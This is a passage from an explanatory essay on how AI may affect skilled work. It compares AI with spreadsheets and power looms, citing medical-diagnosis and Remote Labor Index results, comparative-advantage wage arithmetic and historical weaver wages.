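Some common objections to the comparison are also weak. Autor and Thompson reject the claim that AI is the first machine with abilities that only humans had, because automation has always meant this. Only people could sew clothes until machines did it. Early factories also destroyed the value of skills that artisans had spent decades learning, and left people the simple work of feeding the machines. So earlier machines did not start with easy work and advance slowly enough for workers to keep ahead by learning more.

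The objection about judgment is stronger. The spreadsheet left judgment to accountants, and there is now good evidence that AI systems can do some of it.

### Diagnosing a patient

A study in *Science* (22 October 2026), which Microsoft's AI division described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, argue over them and check them before settling on one. The test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and the doctors had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, each with a price, and decide when they knew enough to name the disease.

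MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83 percent of the cases. Doctors found it in 36 percent when they could use textbooks and web searches, and in 22 percent when they couldn't. On a separate set of more ordinary emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the doctors were right 47 percent of the time.

The shop owner with the misleading budget needed someone to ask whether customers paid late, which a spreadsheet program would not have done. A large part of the diagnosis study tested the ability to choose the next question.

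The gap on the hardest cases probably exaggerates the difference patients would notice, because the doctors in the study were general practitioners and internists, and hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. TechCrunch raised this objection, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work, the system still made well under half as many mistakes as the doctors.

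The study was also a simulation, and it didn't establish whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft and a Boston hospital now plan to study that. A written case already contains some judgment, because somebody examined the patient and decided what to record. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model in an earlier study worked from text alone, while doctors also go by images, sounds and how a patient behaves. That model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of emergency cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

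If AI takes over diagnosis, one of a doctor's most expert tasks, the theory of expertise predicts lower pay for doctors. Autor and Thompson expect nurse practitioners and physician assistants to gain, provided the law lets them do more of what doctors now do. Rural patients far from any specialist might gain most.

### A fifth of whole projects

A diagnosis is a single answer, but most professionals have to deliver finished work that a client will accept. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's.

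When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By the following July the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 21.25 percent, on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the index with the Center. Success did not fall as projects got longer. The models still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

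AI does much better on separate tasks than on whole projects. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that in March 2026, experts judged work by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to be at least as good as a professional's on 83 percent of 220 tasks that took people about seven hours each. The Remote Labor Index, which tests whole projects, also includes far more design and video work.

A success rate of one in five is useful only if an attempt costs little compared with the project. Suppose an attempt costs $50, the Center's usual limit per project, and a client who rejects the result pays a freelancer instead. On a $200 project, the expected cost is $50 plus 79 percent of $200, or about $207, so trying AI first loses money. On a project at the average price of $633, trying AI first lowers the expected cost to about $548. If an attempt cost $5, it would be worth making on any project above about $24.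 Cheaper AI could therefore move a lot of work to machines even if the models got no better, provided clients can tell good work from bad.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which is much of what accountants do. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate whole professions. The criticism is fair, but a spreadsheet program couldn't have completed any of these projects from a written brief.

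### One kind of task or many

The spreadsheet mostly affected people who worked with figures, and the dial telephone affected people who connected calls. Displaced workers could look for jobs that the new machine couldn't do.

General-purpose AI affects many of the jobs that displaced workers might have moved into. Yu and Li make this point about finance, where index funds changed a narrow set of investment tasks but AI can help with monitoring, reporting, drafting and coordinating across a whole firm. Tawil reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the same reasoning to warn that AI could displace half of all entry-level office and professional jobs within one to five years. The job data so far show a much smaller effect, with fewer openings for young workers in some occupations.

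Displaced workers are harder to absorb when a technology affects many occupations at once. Suppose an economy has 100 million workers in 100 equal occupations, and a machine halves the jobs in one of them. The other 99 need to grow by only about half a percent to employ everyone who lost a job. If AI halves the jobs in 40 occupations at once, 20 million people need work, and the other 60 occupations have to grow by a third.

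But how many occupations AI affects doesn't determine what happens inside each one. If AI does only the easy fifth of every job, most workers may well gain, as bookkeeping clerks who kept their jobs did.

### Who does the new work?

When the spreadsheet made analysis cheap, customers wanted more of it, and people had to do the extra work because the program couldn't. If AI can also do the new tasks it makes possible, extra demand may create few jobs.

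Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one employee to watch them. The remaining worker handles four times as many sales, but three people lose their jobs and the machines create no other work for them. Demand for groceries won't grow enough to bring them back.

Autor and Thompson are confident that new kinds of expertise will appear, as flying and plumbing did after earlier inventions. They are less sure that the new expertise will come soon enough or help the people who need it; factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers.

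Checking AI's work is the new task that people mention most often, but AI already does some of that checking. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents did better on the Remote Labor Index when a second agent criticized each draft and sent it back. When the Center tried using AI as the final judge, though, it was too lenient, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent.

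In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It produced a convincing picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge had to open the model in design software, which AI agents still use poorly.

This gives people work only until AI can use the software. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat either one alone, but computers then improved so much that the human partner was no help. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service.

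For now, people are getting some of the new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects. OpenAI stands to benefit from this result, and the freelancers who get these projects may not be the translators who lost work.

### A tool that keeps improving

Generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of its public release, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. VisiCalc spread much more slowly, partly because most people had to buy a computer to use it, whereas most people who tried a chatbot already owned a phone.

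Trying a tool is easier than reorganizing a firm around it. Tawil describes researchers, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects on jobs to take decades because it is unreliable in unusual cases and firms change slowly. They may be right about large firms, but a client can stop hiring a translator without reorganizing anything, so translators may lose work sooner.

The tool's rate of improvement probably matters more than how quickly people adopt it. Excel in 2000 was faster and easier to use than VisiCalc, but both did the same kind of work. A clerk who moved into financial analysis in 1985 could expect spreadsheet programs not to take over that job during the rest of her career. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than eightfold. Someone who starts a two-year course now has to guess which skills AI will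 still lack when the course ends.

### A brief in plain words

The finance chief at Connecticut Mutual could outdo his specialists with a spreadsheet because he knew what to calculate. A tool that needs a skilled operator makes the operator's skill more valuable, but a tool that works without that skill lets less skilled people compete, as satellite navigation did in taxi driving.

It takes less skill to start using AI than a spreadsheet, since a user can describe a problem in a few sentences and get a finished financial model. But the description may leave out something important. HiL-Bench, a Scale Labs test, measures whether an AI agent notices that information is missing and asks the right question. The leading AI model scored about 80 and GPT-6 Astra about 65. A good accountant therefore still has an advantage with a client who doesn't know what to mention, but a much smaller one than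 with spreadsheets, which don't ask questions.

### Work for everyone, at a price

The usual reply to all this is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in whatever they give up least to do, even if someone else does everything better. Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of a master weaver in Lancashire around 1800 who could do everything his apprentice did twice as fast. An hour he spent winding yarn was an hour away from the loom, so the apprentice wound the yarn. By the same reasoning, people will have work as long as computing power is scarce, because its owners will use it where it is worth most. The newsletter Import AI (2026) sets the rising scores on the Remote Labor Index against comparative advantage.

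Suppose that in an hour a computer running AI can write 20 contract drafts or complete 10 sets of books, and a person can write one draft or complete two sets of books. The computer is better at both, but it could write two drafts in the time it takes to complete a set of books, while a person could write only half a draft. People should therefore do the books.

The cost of computing still limits what accountants can charge. If an hour of computing costs $600, AI can produce a set of books for $60, so nobody will pay a person more than $60 for the same work. The table shows what happens as computing gets cheaper.

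| Price of an hour of computing | AI's cost for a set of books | Most a person can earn per hour on books | Most a person can earn per hour on drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $60 | $120 | $30 |
| $200 | $20 | $40 | $10 |
| $50 | $5 | $10 | $2.50 |
| $5 | $0.50 | $1 | $0.25 |

In every row a person earns four times as much from books as from drafts, so the comparative advantage never disappears. But the highest possible pay falls from $120 an hour to $1. At that wage most people couldn't pay their rent, and in countries with a minimum wage no employer could legally hire them.

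The things AI makes also get cheaper. A draft costs $30 in the top row and 25 cents in the bottom one, so an hour's pay buys four drafts in both rows. Workers still lose because they also need housing, land and other things that computers can't make cheaper.

The master weaver needed his apprentice because he had only so many hours in a day, but owners of computers can build more computers. Econlib replies that physics will limit this. A system as capable as GPT-3.5 became 280 times cheaper to run between 2022 and 2024, but Econlib estimates that transistors can only get about 140 times smaller. That limit isn't very reassuring, because chips did not become anything like 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as better software. Econlib's stronger argument is that electricity and land will stay scarce and that cheaper computing will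 find new uses, both of which would keep the price of computing up.

### When computers can do all the essential work

The economist Pascual Restrepo extended this argument to its conclusion in a 2025 model. In the model, as computing power grows, computers take over all the work that economic growth depends on, though people may keep some other work. According to Econlib's summary, a worker's pay settles at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

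If a country has 100 workers and its computers can do the work of another 100, workers receive half of all income. If the computers can do the work of 9,900 people, total output is fifty times larger and the workers' share is 1 percent. Each worker's wage still buys the same amount of goods, but workers have to bid for houses against the owners of the computers, who are now far richer.

Autor and Thompson describe a similar future as one of two scenarios for advanced AI. In it, machines do everything better and more cheaply, and most people have nothing to sell. Labour, which now receives about 60 percent of income in rich countries, would no longer be scarce, though beach houses and social status still would be. They doubt that the owners of the machines would share generously, and fear that a democracy might not last if most voters lived on payments from others. They also expect trouble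 well before that point if labour's share of income falls quickly.

Autor and Thompson's other scenario is much closer to the spreadsheet's history. New jobs appear that people failed to imagine, as farmers in 1900 failed to imagine software engineers. The transition is the hard part, because the people with the new expertise are usually not the ones who had the old expertise. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still have jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

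To prepare for both scenarios, they propose giving everyone a share in productive assets from birth. In Restrepo's model, this would help more than training because nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers.

### The handloom weavers

In their 2024 paper *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson compare AI with the power loom rather than the spreadsheet. Before the power loom, weavers in Lancashire made cotton cloth by hand, often at home. Spinning machines had made yarn plentiful in the late eighteenth century, so merchants needed more weavers, and young people could easily find a place to learn the trade.

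In Bolton, a cotton town, handloom weavers earned an average of 33 shillings a week in 1795, according to Eric Hobsbawm's *The Age of Revolution*. Their average wage fell to 14 shillings by 1815 and was five and a half shillings, a sixth of the 1795 wage, from 1829 to 1834. Prices also fell after 1815, but by much less than weavers' pay.

Power looms were still rare in 1815, so they can't explain the first part of the fall. Newcomers had crowded into a trade that was fairly easy to learn, much as drivers did after Uber arrived. Then the looms improved and spread, and factories wiped out the handloom trade.

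The weavers' experience began rather like the accountants'. Machines took over spinning, a related task, and demand for weaving grew. Anyone who studied the trade in 1795 would have found that automation was good for weavers.

The number of factory weavers grew through the nineteenth century, as Bessen found, but many of them were women and children who had never owned a handloom. Autor and Thompson estimate that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only when it also brings new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related work, and that workers need bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. In 1821, the economist David Ricardo added a chapter to his 1817 book, admitting that machinery could harm workers.

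The weavers are an imperfect guide to AI as well. They depended on one main task, and no law required anyone to buy handwoven cloth, so they resemble translators more than auditors. Like the spreadsheet, the power loom did only one kind of work, so the weavers' story can't show what happens when a machine spreads to many occupations at once.

### Why the spreadsheet is the story people tell

Occupations that grow after automation have more people to describe what happened than occupations that shrink. Suppose machines transform 20 occupations that each employ 100,000 people. Ten of them grow to 150,000, and the other ten shrink to 10,000. Afterwards 1.5 million people work in the occupations that grew and 100,000 in those that shrank. If everybody describes what happened to their own occupation, 15 out of 16 people will describe growth, although half the occupations lost 90% of their workers.

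The lesson also depends on which people and dates we choose. The spreadsheet is an encouraging example if we look at accountants, but less so if we look at clerks who retired early. Bank tellers were a success story in 2004 but not in 2025. People who want to warn about AI can be just as selective, by starting the weavers' story when their wages peaked and leaving out everyone who could afford a second shirt because of the power loom.

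A fairer method is to choose past cases by what the machine did, before looking at what happened to the workers. The dial telephone and satellite navigation, for example, each took over a job's main task and needed no skilled operator, and the existing workers did badly. The spreadsheet took over one supporting task for accountants, who did much better. AI resembles the spreadsheet in some occupations and the dial telephone in others, and an occupation can move from one group to the other as AI improves.
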